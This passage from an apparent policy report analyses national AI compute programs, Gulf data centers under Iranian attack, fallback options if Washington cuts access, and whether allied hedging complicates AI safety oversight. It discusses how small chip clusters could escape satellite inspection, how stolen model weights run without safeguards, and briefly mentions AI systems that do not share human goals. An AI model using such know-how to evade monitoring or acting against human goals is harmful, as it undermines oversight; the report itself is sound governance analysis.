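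There may also have been a private motive. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and its president's brother, controls G42. Four days before Donald Trump's second inauguration, he and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. Trump disclosed $263 million in income from the sale. MGX also used the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), and Senator Elizabeth Warren called on Commerce Secretary Lutnick to testify about the rule.

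The White House denies any conflict of interest, and Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress he had not discussed the chips with the Trump family. The UAE had lobbied for the rule change since the Biden administration, and its role in the war might have been enough to secure it. No public evidence shows that the investment led to it. But critics in Congress already link the UAE's chip access to the president's finances, which makes that access a likely target for the next administration.

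### Data centers within range of Iran

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. In March, Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said drones had hit the two Emirati sites directly, damaging the buildings and disrupting power. Six months later, Amazon was still reporting disruption to its cloud services in the region.

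In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its construction site. Two people familiar with the project confirmed the location to Reuters. The site is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war.

Officials in the UAE began to rethink the campus soon after the first attacks. Reuters, citing six unnamed people, reported in September that the officials would probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of one huge site. They were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete, underground halls, and sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. The first phase would go ahead at the current site with some extra protection. G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the company continuously reviewed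 the details.

Khazna says that the war did not delay construction, mainly because it had already bought hundreds of pieces of equipment and stored them on site. The company was reassuring customers who had been asking whether it was still building, but its claim is consistent with Reuters' report that the changes mostly affect the later phases.

The later phases will probably cost more because each extra site needs its own grid connection, backup generators and cooling. Splitting the chips across sites also makes them less useful for large training runs. Carnegie's model of data center returns, which ranked the UAE first, included none of this.

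Insurance is another cost. Ordinary property policies usually exclude war damage, so the owner of a data center in the Gulf must buy separate cover, get a government to share the risk, or accept that it could lose billions of dollars' worth of chips. Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official, told Reuters that the war had been an "economic earthquake" for states that had long promoted themselves as safe places to invest. He expected all of them to look for ways to reassure their partners.

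The region remains at risk of attack. On 10 October the Houthis, an Iranian-backed group in Yemen, attacked Riyadh's main airport, killing at least 13 people and injuring more than 300. Saudi Arabia then postponed its largest investment conference until next year. The same month, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guards warned that AI facilities across the region could become targets if the conflict resumed.

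The compute-concentration strategy relies on large data centers being too big to hide, which also makes them easier to target with missiles. An American company can write off a damaged site and move its customers' work to Texas or Finland, but a Gulf ministry that needs its data to stay in the country cannot move its work abroad. The UAE's partnership with the United States brought it the chips but also made it a target. Hiding the data centers inside mountains could protect them, but it would make them harder for foreign inspectors to monitor.

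### Whom each side is hedging against

Taken literally, Al Otaiba's claim that the UAE is not hedging is mostly right about the United States. An American embargo would stop new chips from reaching both Gulf countries, and American companies could withdraw the models they run there. The UAE would keep the chips it owned and its own models, such as the Arabic model Jais, but these are small compared with what it would lose.

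The UAE and Saudi Arabia are mainly hedging against a fall in demand for oil. They have capital, land and energy now, and want to build another export industry before that happens. Al Otaiba said the Abu Dhabi campus could serve about half of the world's population, and Al Olama wants the UAE to supply AI to countries that cannot build their own models. The UAE would be another foreign supplier to those countries, and its own supply depends on Washington.

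China is a second option that both countries have partly given up. In 2024, G42 dropped its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, TikTok's owner, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*. The promise Reuters describes covers the UAE's AI ties but not its trade, and both monarchies still sell oil to China. If the United States cut off their chip supply, China would be the obvious place to turn, though Huawei would struggle to supply chips at the scale they want.

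This gives Washington a reason to hedge too. Its licenses keep the Gulf states buying from Nvidia rather than Huawei, and the April 2027 deadline lets it reconsider G42's access within months. The United States also gains sites for American AI companies while its own grid is short of capacity. The Middle East Institute makes the strongest version of this case, arguing that the country with the most computing power will lead in AI and that the United States can stay ahead of China only by building abroad as well as at home.

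### French sites and Emirati money

France is also using the Gulf to hedge, but against the United States. In February 2025, President Macron and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, agreed to build an AI campus of up to 1 gigawatt in France, with an investment of €30 to 50 billion. That May, MGX formed a joint venture with Mistral, the French state investment bank Bpifrance, and Nvidia to build a campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the venture at more than $30 billion.

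France gets a site under French law, a large supply of computing for Mistral, and an investor that is not an American hyperscaler. EuroHPC JU expects to spend at most €5 billion on seven gigafactories, so with Emirati money France can build at a scale that European budgets do not allow.

The venture does much less for France's chip supply, because Nvidia is a partner and the United States could restrict Nvidia's exports. The investor, MGX, also relies on the Commerce Department's goodwill for its own chip imports, so it would have a lot to lose by siding with France in a dispute with Washington. For the UAE, the venture is a modest way to own computing outside the range of Iranian missiles, worth about 2% of the $1.4 trillion the country has pledged to invest in the United States.

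### Surveillance, smuggling and stolen models

Neither country has an elected legislature that can overrule its government, and in the UAE the man in charge of national security also controls the main AI company. AI models could help security services search messages, recognize faces and track critics. The July rule allows the UAE's government agencies to import chips for their own use without a license. It also makes it easier to export items to them in the "crime control" category, which the United States uses to limit sales of police equipment to governments that might abuse it.

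None of the safeguards the Commerce Department describes in the rule would prevent this. They are meant to stop American technology from reaching third countries, above all China. OpenAI or Microsoft could refuse to let a security service use their models for surveillance, but they could not stop the government from running an open-weight model on its own chips.

The safeguards against smuggling are better. The final recipient of the chips and everyone who will use them must be on the approved list. The department keeps an export control officer in the UAE and still applies its rules against particular uses and users. Chips in a data center that OpenAI and Oracle run are also much easier to count than chips that pass through small resellers. But the government learns from license applications what exporters want to ship before it leaves, and the department expects about 50 fewer applications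 a year.

The chips could also help a Chinese developer while staying in Abu Dhabi. American rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent computing power abroad, and the July rule adds no restriction on cloud customers. The unpublished conditions of 2025 may restrict them.

Having a model stolen could do more harm than losing some chips. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can run it without the developer's safeguards. If OpenAI serves its best models from Abu Dhabi, their weights have to be on servers there, and foreign hackers, a bribed employee, or the host government could steal them. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told the Wall Street Journal that the UAE had been "a great partner with Iran" but had not necessarily shown that it could keep a data center secure.

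American data centers face hackers and bribery too, and the UAE has a strong reason to protect its partners' secrets, because a single proven theft could end its supply of chips. That reason would weaken if the UAE expected to lose the chips anyway, for example in April 2027. American ownership of G42 might help, since US courts and inspectors could reach the company more easily, but the UAE would still control the police and soldiers outside the data centers.

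## What the programs protect against

Most of these governments want growth from AI as much as protection from Washington, so their programs guard against some American decisions better than others. CNAS sorts the motives into security, economic gain, culture and autonomy. CSET uses three broader categories: national interest (security and prosperity), technological sovereignty (controlling sensitive data and infrastructure and relying less on foreign suppliers), and soft power (influence through culture and standards). It puts France under technological sovereignty, Singapore under soft power, and India under all three.

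Neither assigns a motive to Japan, South Korea or the Gulf states. The last column of this table uses CNAS's terms for what each government has mainly said and funded.

| Program | Chips running | Chips planned | Public money | Chip supplier | Operator | Models available | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | none | 220,000 H100-equivalents, later 600,000 | €2 billion firm, up to €10 billion | probably Nvidia, AMD or Qualcomm | European-led consortia | whatever each site hosts | autonomy, economy |
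| EuroStack | none | no target | no budget (proposal for €300 billion) | European, in the long run | European companies | European, mostly open-source | autonomy |
| Japan (Noetra) | none of its own | 27,500 Rubin chips in 2028 | about ¥1 trillion ($6.3 billion) over five years, mostly provisional | Nvidia | Noetra | PLaMo and others; Noetra's first due by March 2027 | economy |
| South Korea | at least 10,000 | 50,000 for the government, up to 260,000 in all | $3.5 billion for the frontier program | Nvidia | Korean companies and institutes | A.X K2, K-EXAONE and others | economy, security |
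| India | over 45,000 on offer, most of them idle | 58,000 | $1.1 billion over five years | Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Amazon, Google | Indian cloud companies | small models from Sarvam, Soket and others | economy |
| UAE | over 4,000 in Abu Dhabi's government cloud, others unpublished | up to 5 gigawatts | $3.54 billion for the government cloud | Nvidia | OpenAI, Oracle, G42 | Jais and American models | economy |
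| Saudi Arabia | number unpublished | more than 6 gigawatts by 2034 | no total; state funds own Humain | Nvidia, AMD | Humain, Amazon, xAI | mainly American models | economy |

The EU's chip count is in H100-equivalents, while Japan's is in physical Rubin chips, each several times as fast as an H100.

Spending is even harder to compare. CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two thirds of all disclosed spending on sovereign AI, but its total combines announced plans with money already spent. Since April, the share of projects that disclose no foreign partner has risen from 31% to 37%. Governments may be becoming more self-reliant, or they may just be disclosing less.

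### Three American decisions

CSET uses a common description of AI as five layers: energy, chips, infrastructure (such as data centers and clouds), models and applications. Washington could interfere with any of three layers. It could withdraw a frontier model from foreigners, as it did in June 2026, refuse licenses for new chips, or order an American cloud company to stop serving a customer or hand over the customer's data. The table shows what each program would still have in each case.

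| Program | After losing a frontier model | After losing new chips | After an order to a US cloud company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU gigafactories | open-weight and European models, once a site opens | nothing yet | the site, except what American companies rent or run |
| EuroStack | European models, if Europe builds them | old chips, until Europe makes its own | nearly everything, if Europe builds it |
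| Japan | weaker Japanese models | chips at Japanese cloud companies | Noetra and domestic clouds |
| South Korea | weaker Korean models | about 21,000 government chips | domestic data centers |
| India | small Indian models | over 45,000 chips | subsidized chips, but not the foreign clouds most companies use |
| UAE | Jais | chips already imported | G42's own systems, but not Oracle's cloud |
| Saudi Arabia | open-weight models on Humain's chips | chips already imported | Humain's own cloud |

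EuroStack does well only as a proposal, because nobody has funded it. Of the funded programs, Japan's and South Korea's leave their countries with something useful in all three cases, though South Korea has far more chips of its own than Japan, which would have to rent them.

### Losing a model

A country that loses access to an American model needs another model and enough chips to run it, and the chips are the easier part. South Korea's government expects about 2,000 B200 chips to serve 10 million people a day with its free AI service, or 5,000 people per chip. An H100 is only about 40% as fast as a B200, so the nearly 13,000 H100s among India's first subsidized chips could serve roughly 25 million people, about a quarter of the number of Indians who use ChatGPT. The South Korean figure is a plan that assumes light use, and a programmer whose AI agent works all day needs far more computing.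 Still, India's idle chips, a waste of money in normal times, would be a useful reserve.

The replacement would usually be an open-weight model running on the country's own servers. CNAS finds that most countries think of model sovereignty as the ability to run, change and govern a model at home, whoever first built it.

Of the 25 projects in the CNAS index that disclose which open-weight model they built on, 14 used Llama, from the American company Meta. Most of the others used models from Mistral, Google or Alibaba. An American open-weight model is a reasonable hedge against a US government order, because Washington cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Washington could still stop American companies from publishing new versions, and the old ones would then slowly fall behind.

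South Korea's contest offers other allies some protection too. SK Telecom published A.X K1 under a license that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, even commercially. One aim of the model, according to its technical report as cited by CNAS, is to "reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models". The Polish or Philippine government could download it today, but could not count on getting a Noetra model.

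None of these models matches what users lost in June, and the Korean ones score far below the leading American model. A weaker model may be good enough to summarize documents or answer routine questions from the public. It would be much less useful to a bank that relied on Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems.

Fable 5 was back in less than three weeks. An unprepared office might have needed that long to test an open-weight model and adapt its software, so switching to another American model was easier. A domestic fallback would be much more useful if an order covered every leading American model or lasted for months. No order has done either, but the legal claim behind the June order would apply equally to OpenAI's or Google's models.

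*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (Song, Tsukioka and colleagues, 2026), a Tony Blair Institute paper, recommends enough domestic computing to keep critical services such as health care and national security running if outside access fails. It also argues that most countries cannot afford to copy frontier systems and do not need to. The figures for running models support this argument, since a few thousand chips and a tested open-weight model would cover many basic services at far lower cost than a gigafactory.

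### Losing new chips

If Washington refused new licenses, a country could keep using the chips it already had for several years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that operators replace chips and servers every three to six years. A country that cared more about supply than profit could probably use its chips longer, although some would fail each year and spare parts would run out.

A chip that India or South Korea installed in 2026 should therefore be useful until some time between 2029 and 2032. President Trump's term ends in January 2029, so chips already in place would probably outlast a cutoff by his administration, and their owners would have time to negotiate with the next one. This may be the best protection domestic chips offer against an embargo, but it applies only to chips delivered before the embargo begins.

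The EU's gigafactories do not yet provide any computing capacity. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reports that the Commission expects to choose the winners in early 2027 and start construction the same year. Noetra's cluster is due in 2028. If Washington refused licenses next spring, Europe and Japan would have only their existing supercomputers and commercial clouds.

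Old chips become inadequate for training sooner than for daily use. Sales of AI computing power have been doubling about every nine months. If the world's total stock grew at the same rate and a country could buy no more chips, its share would fall to a sixteenth of its original size in three years. Its hospitals could still use the same software, but its developers could not keep up with American ones.

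A country could turn to China for chips, though Huawei makes far fewer than Nvidia. CSET notes that Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, already markets "sovereign" packages of Chinese models and on-site hardware to foreign governments. A country that bought one would depend on Beijing instead of Washington and might lose its place in Pax Silica.

### Losing a cloud company

An order to an American cloud company would affect email, databases and payroll as well as AI. Most of the programs pay for AI chips and models, so they would do little to help a company in Nayara's position. EuroStack and the EU's proposed cloud law address ordinary cloud services, but neither is in force.

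EuroHPC JU wants each gigafactory's operational data to be out of reach of foreign courts and security agencies in practice as well as in law, and it lists foreign export restrictions among the risks to guard against. But these conditions may not cover the capacity that hyperscalers rent and resell. Sites also have until four years after opening to meet the requirement for European-controlled software, so a site that opened in 2029 could depend on American cloud software until 2033, and Washington could block updates to that software.

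Abu Dhabi's government cloud is more exposed. Oracle runs it on more than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, on infrastructure owned by G42's cloud company. CNAS puts the budget at $3.54 billion, or almost $900,000 per chip, so it must cover far more than the hardware. The project's backers stress that sensitive government data does not leave the emirate. That passes the location test from the European cloud debate, but an American court could still demand data that Oracle controls, and an American order could stop Oracle from running the service.

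Domestic computing protects only customers who move to it before the order arrives. Humain would keep its own cloud in Saudi Arabia but lose Amazon's zone in Riyadh. In Japan, a company that rents from Sakura Internet would notice little. Indian users of the subsidized chips would also be safe, since Indian companies run them, but most of India's IT industry prefers foreign clouds.

### Could the new sites train a frontier model?

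A country that trains its own frontier model has less to fear from losing an American one. Whether a site could do this depends partly on how long the training run would take:

training days = operations needed ÷ (number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilization × 86,400)

An operation is a single addition or multiplication. Utilization is the share of their rated speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because the chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory and from one another. A day has 86,400 seconds.

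Grok 4, which xAI released in 2025, took an estimated 5×10^26 operations to train. A site with 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second (roughly the speed of an H100), would perform about 3×10^24 operations a day at 35% utilization. Training Grok 4 there would take about 165 days, or 331 days if half the chips were busy serving users.

This is the EU's large gigafactory at its minimum full size. The 35% is an assumption. At 50%, the run would take about 116 days.

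A site with 100,000 of Nvidia's current Blackwell chips could finish sooner, in 66 days. Nvidia rates these chips at about 2.5×10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, the same precision as the H100 figure. Chips run about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which SK Telecom used to train A.X K1, so a developer who can train that way could roughly halve all these times.

Faster chips do not necessarily make a gigafactory faster, because the minimum is set in H100-equivalents and a consortium may buy fewer chips. The official formula could even lead to a slower site, because it counts low-precision 4-bit arithmetic, which is more useful for running models than for training them. Under this formula, a Blackwell chip would count as roughly 3.4 H100s, although it is only 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. A site could then meet the 100,000 minimum with about 29,000 Blackwell chips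 and need about 230 days for the run. EuroHPC JU also has a fixed list of scores for common chips, which may rate Blackwell differently.

A large site must, however, eventually support 150 megawatts of computing, enough for about 75,000 Blackwell chips if it uses as much power per chip as OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. A consortium that used all of that power could finish in about 88 days. But bidders may argue for less power, and they get no extra EU money for building above the minimum.

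The table gives times for the same run at other sites, with 35% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic. It treats Rubin chips as no faster than Blackwell chips, so the times for Japan and South Korea's frontier program are upper limits.

| Site | Chips | Days with all chips | Days with half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large gigafactory, phase 1 | 40,000 H100-equivalents | 413 | 827 |
| Large gigafactory, phase 2 | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 165 | 331 |
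| Noetra, from 2028 | 27,500 Rubin | up to 240 | up to 480 |
| South Korea's frontier program | 10,000 Rubin | up to 660 | up to 1,320 |
| One team in South Korea's contest | 1,000 B200 | about 18 years | about 36 years |
| G42's first license | 35,000 Blackwell | 189 | 378 |
| Stargate Abilene, December 2025 | 100,000 Blackwell | 66 | 132 |
| Colossus 2, September 2026 | about 470,000 Blackwell, if it uses as much power per chip as Abilene | 14 | 28 |

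Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that Abilene had 100,000 chips running by December 2025, seven months before the EU opened its competition. Together, those chips have two and a half times the minimum raw speed for a large gigafactory at full size. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, xAI's site in Tennessee, first among operating AI data centers, at about 946 megawatts, more than six times the power a large gigafactory must have.

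Noetra and a fully built gigafactory could therefore repeat the Grok 4 training run in less than a year, but not until 2028 or later, at least three years after xAI. By then, frontier developers will probably be using far more operations. Developers also need a lot of computing for experiments before the main run.

The table omits India because its chips are spread across too many companies for a single training run. A South Korean team with a thousand chips can train a useful model, but not one on this scale.

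### What a year's delay costs

Since only chips that have arrived offer any protection, construction time matters to governments as well as investors. The financial model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues puts a price on it. They compare the same 100-megawatt data center, a little smaller than a medium gigafactory at full size, in Australia, Canada, Finland, France, Germany, India, South Korea, the UAE, the United Kingdom and the United States. For each country they work out what the site would be worth to a large American cloud company:

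1. They estimate the cost of the building, which varies by country, and of Nvidia's GB200 systems, which contain Blackwell chips.
2. They estimate how long the site takes to start running. They average two cases, one in which it waits for the grid and one in which it generates its own power from gas until the grid is ready. Reaching full capacity takes another year.
3. They assume a chip rents for $10 an hour at first and is in use 70% of the time. The price falls as newer chips appear, and the owner replaces all the chips every four years.
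4. They subtract running costs and taxes over twelve years and add a resale value of eight times average annual earnings. They discount the result by about 6% a year, because money that arrives later is worth less.

An American site is worth roughly $10 billion. Opening it a year late would cost about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value, and doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million.

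The $550 million looks small next to the site's revenue of nearly $200 million a month at full capacity because the model treats that revenue as postponed rather than lost, and postpones the chip purchases too. Delaying $10 billion by one year at a 6% discount rate costs about $570 million, which is roughly the whole effect. The result therefore depends heavily on the discount rate, and a developer that had to borrow at 10% would lose much more. So would a company that needs the chips to keep up with its rivals, because the model leaves out the value of having a better AI model sooner.

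The time from announcement or the start of construction to first operation varies widely:

| Country | Months to first operation |
|---|---|
| UAE | 22 |
| United States | 24 |
| United Kingdom | 34 |
| South Korea | 40 |
| Germany | 42 |

The other countries mostly take two to three years. EuroHPC JU gives gigafactories at most 18 months from contract signing, which is less than the model estimates for any country. A consortium could start earlier or use a building that already has power, as several French sites do. OpenAI switched on the first 147 megawatts at Abilene in 13 months, so 18 months is possible, but a German site starting from scratch would very likely be late.

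The estimates cover ten countries, but not Japan or Saudi Arabia. Phillips-Robins and colleagues have moderate to high confidence in the American times, for which they had about twenty projects, and moderate to low confidence in the rest. They leave out the time needed to find land and get the first permits. They also assume that a chip earns the same everywhere, although they found that rental prices were 23% higher in South Korea, which would make South Korea more attractive than its rank suggests.

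War is the largest omission from the main ranking, but two separate scenarios estimate its effect. With a six-month delay, 10% higher building costs and moderately priced war insurance, a site in the UAE would be worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a year's delay, 20% higher costs and more expensive insurance, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth, 7.8% behind the United States. Both scenarios are guesses about a conflict that could resume.

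The model measures an investor's return, so it leaves out the harm a delay does to a government that wants the site as a hedge. Builders usually install the chips last, so a German site would have cost a great deal of money for 42 months without offering any protection, and Washington could have blocked the chips at any time before they arrived.

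## Whether allied hedging weakens AI safety

Late openings and small budgets are a problem for governments that want protection from Washington. Supporters of the compute-concentration strategy worry less about delays than about successful hedging, which they fear would add competitors to the AI race, give inspectors more sites to watch, divide the democracies and make dangerous uses of AI harder to contain.

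How serious these dangers are depends on what a government builds. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the Geneva foundation ICT4Peace, distinguishes control over infrastructure, such as data centers and clouds, from the ambition to train frontier models at home. He considers control over infrastructure largely compatible with international cooperation. He worries more about national frontier projects, because a competing country has less reason to accept safety limits from outside.

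### More competitors in the AI race

If Japanese, Korean and European developers reached the frontier, the leaders would face more close rivals and have more reason to skip tests. Each newcomer would also have its own reasons to hurry.

So far no allied program is close to the frontier. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts only two jurisdictions in the world as developers of frontier models. Noetra and the EU's gigafactories could not repeat xAI's Grok 4 training run until at least three years after xAI did it. South Korea's new program aims to match the best Chinese open-weight models, which American laboratories already compete with.

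Much of the new capacity may never train a large model. The industry experts who criticize the gigafactories estimate that about 70% of demand is for inference, and government bodies are the largest user group for India's subsidized chips. Using chips for work such as translating a tax office's letters puts no pressure on OpenAI. The Gulf's chips may do more to speed up the race, since many of them would go to American developers who already lead it.

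South Korea provides the best evidence that allied hedging speeds up the AI race. Its science ministry decided it needed a frontier program after Claude Mythos appeared, so an American advance led another government to spend more. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, warns in a 2026 essay that making middle powers more alert to AI's importance could shorten the time until someone builds superintelligence, AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The essay does not estimate the effect, which is probably small at today's budgets. South Korea plans to put $3.5 billion into its program, while Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026 alone.

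*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) estimates that Europe and other "bridge powers" could probably produce frontier models within a few years by pooling existing and planned compute, although they would need much more investment to keep up afterwards. This estimate assumes that governments would let a single project use machines they are buying for many purposes. The paper also finds that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China, but that count includes researchers who moved to California and may not want to return.

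The allied programs would also matter more if the leaders stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If only the United States and China paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a worldwide halt, so they have a reason to stress that everyone must join. But they are right that a follower becomes the front-runner when the leaders stop, so a Korean or European project that adds little to the race today could break a future pause.

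### More sites to watch and more models to guard

Many proposals for international oversight assume that frontier training is too large to hide. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) relies on this assumption for all the institutions it proposes, including an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency. Government money could enable a few more developers to train frontier models, and inspectors would have to check each of them.

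*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines which parts of an inspection system would fail first. Inspectors would have to stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, track new chips from the factory to a monitored site, and find undeclared chips. Finding hidden chips becomes much harder as sites shrink. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building, so satellites can usually find it. A site a tenth of that size can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single analysis that covered only four smaller sites, and it assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the site.

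Most of the planned allied sites, including Noetra's cluster and even the smallest gigafactories, are well above that size. India's subsidized chips would be harder to see from above, because each company has only about 3,000 on average. But the Indian government knows which companies have them, since it subsidizes their customers. Public programs usually announce where a site is and who runs it, so they add little to the problem of finding hidden chips. A security service that quietly built a small cluster would add more, and the UAE's proposed mountain sites might too.

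The allies' dependence on Nvidia also makes oversight easier, because the chips for Noetra and the gigafactories will come from the few factories that Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could track. A European chip industry, as EuroStack proposes, and Rapidus's plant in Japan would do the most to free allies from American suppliers, but they would also make chips harder to track by adding factories to inspect. A plant for advanced chips is too big to hide, so the added difficulty would mostly be the cost of inspections and getting consent for them.

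Allied governments could accept inspectors at their sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centers as possible now, but labor-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. EuroHPC JU already requires a technical audit before it pays a gigafactory, so the consortia will be used to outside checks. Privacy may be a bigger obstacle than engineering, because an inspector checking what the chips are doing might see some of the data that sovereign compute is supposed to protect. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study disputes over sovereignty and acknowledge that these could cause an agreement to fail before its technical limits do.

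More sites could also give thieves more places to steal a model. This danger mostly concerns American models on foreign servers, as planned at Stargate UAE, since a thief gains nothing from copying a Korean model that its developer has already published. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) argues that if Washington shares its best AI only with a trusted circle, allies will have to run hardened data centers and guard model weights to join. Phillips-Robins and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies agree on common security standards as part of a deal on chip access. An ally that refused to host American models because it did not trust Washington would not create this risk.

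### What an agreement to slow AI would ask of new compute holders

One of the strictest proposals, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored site, where inspectors would at first have constant physical access. Nvidia commonly sells its B200 chips in servers of eight, and one such server would exceed that threshold. Countries could still run existing models.

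Other proposals set much higher limits. Koopmanschap and Barten list the limits proposed in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*. Stauffacher would apply binding rules only above 10^26 to 10^27 operations, and only to systems that are also much more capable than earlier ones. The last column of the table shows how long a gigafactory with 100,000 H100-equivalents, at 35% utilization, would take to reach each limit.

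| Limit (operations) | Proposal | What happens above it | Time to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | approval and monitoring | 5 minutes |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | ban | 8 hours |
| 10^25 | *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | ban | 3 days |
| 10^25 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | license | 3 days |
| 10^26 to 10^27 | Stauffacher | binding safety rules | 33 to 331 days |
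| 10^27 | *A Narrow Path*, *Keep the Future Human* | ban | 331 days |

The allied model projects could continue for years under the highest limits, but not under the lowest. SK Telecom trained A.X K1 for 73 days on at least 1,024 chips. At the same utilization, that is roughly 2×10^24 operations, twice what Scher and colleagues would allow. Under that limit, Noetra and South Korea's frontier program could keep their chips running but would have to give up large training runs.

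A worldwide halt on training better models would make a modest hedge more valuable, because an open-weight model that a ministry had downloaded would stay about as far behind the best American model as it was when the halt began. The ministry would need chips to run the model, but it would not need a national frontier project.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes checks that declared chips are doing only permitted work, such as running existing models. It also describes classifiers that would scan users' prompts and the models' answers for signs of forbidden research. A hospital that chose a sovereign cloud for confidentiality would probably object to this scanning.

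MIRI's proposed agreement to restrict AI research would need to include countries with many advanced chips, so allied computing programs would increase the number of governments it has to win over. MIRI argues that each country outside the agreement costs the members money to monitor and gives forbidden research somewhere to move. The agreement would attract these countries with access to the members' supervised computing, and punish those that stayed out by banning imports of their AI services and cutting off their chips. The United States and China would run it at first, through a council that could later admit others. An ally that built its own computing because it distrusted Washington would therefore have to let Washington and Beijing decide what its data centers may do.

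Stauffacher doubts that most countries will accept binding rules unless they also get access to the technology, for example through shared regional computing and help with adapting open models. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and many developing countries think the nuclear powers have not kept that promise. By Stauffacher's reasoning, an ally with enough computing to run its own hospitals and ministries might more readily accept a limit on AI training.

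A cruder proposal, from Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, is for the United States and China to agree to cap new data center capacity, measured in gigawatts. If the cap covered only those two countries, American companies could build in India or the UAE instead, so host countries would need limits too. The EU, with less than 5% of the world's AI compute, would have good reason to oppose a cap that froze its share.

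Middle powers could also start an agreement themselves. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a pact that would take effect once its members had 20% of both world GDP and world population. The EU and India together might just qualify. Members would restrict trade with any country that pursued superintelligence, including superpowers, and increase the penalties as its research became more dangerous. Their leverage would come from their markets and from chipmaking equipment, so they would not need large data centers of their own.

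### A split among the democracies

Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that in a divided West, middle powers would "cut their own arrangements with Beijing or form countervailing blocs among themselves". They expect these blocs to be too small to compete with China, or to tie democracies to governments that do not share their principles. The United States would have to compete with China alone, while allies kept asking it for sensitive technology in separate deals. The split could hurt safety because governments that distrust one another are less likely to report accidents or test models together, and because a smaller lead over China would increase the pressure to hurry.

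Little of this has happened so far. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization* lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders of China's rival body, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries, but no EU member. The EU, Japan, South Korea, India and the UAE have all joined Pax Silica while building their own computing, and all plan to use mainly American chips. Hedging has therefore accompanied closer formal ties to Washington.

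Forethought recommends a kind of hedge that could cause a real split. Its essay advises middle powers to make themselves useful to the United States while keeping a credible option of turning to China if Washington denies them frontier AI. It advises against building their own frontier AI because they would struggle to catch up. For the threat to work, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead of the United States, which the essay concedes is far outside what politicians would now consider.

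Selling China the best chipmaking machines would damage the compute-concentration strategy more than any allied data center would, because China is making slow progress on its own versions. Allies might never carry out a threat to sell them, but Washington would believe the threat only if allies had made some real preparations.

Defenders of hedging can answer that the United States is causing much of the division itself. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, who want an American-led coalition, list tariffs on allies and "capricious diplomacy that undermines trust in domestic firms" among the ways governments could spoil it. The June order against Anthropic fits that description, as does the draft State Department letter telling partners that they cannot combine Pax Silica with conflicting initiatives. AI Frontiers similarly argues that pressuring partners into exclusive deals can drive some of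 them to the other side, especially if China offers cheaper AI on easier terms.

Most of these programs began before the Anthropic order and have industrial motives too, so American conduct only partly explains them. But the order made them easier to defend, and a demand for exclusivity would force allies into a choice they have so far avoided. Brookings suggests that allies work inside Pax Silica where their interests match Washington's, and alongside it where they need their own capacity. That could include binding agreements to buy from each other's companies. This approach would keep the coalition together only if Washington tolerated it.

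### Dangerous uses

Forethought's essay also lists the drawbacks of a world with many strong AI powers. Its author, who lives in Britain and admits to being biased in favor of middle powers, calls the list a brainstorm and does not argue for each item:

- War becomes more likely.
- Competition can become extreme, with countries racing to build a dangerous technology or to hand power to AI systems that do not share human goals.
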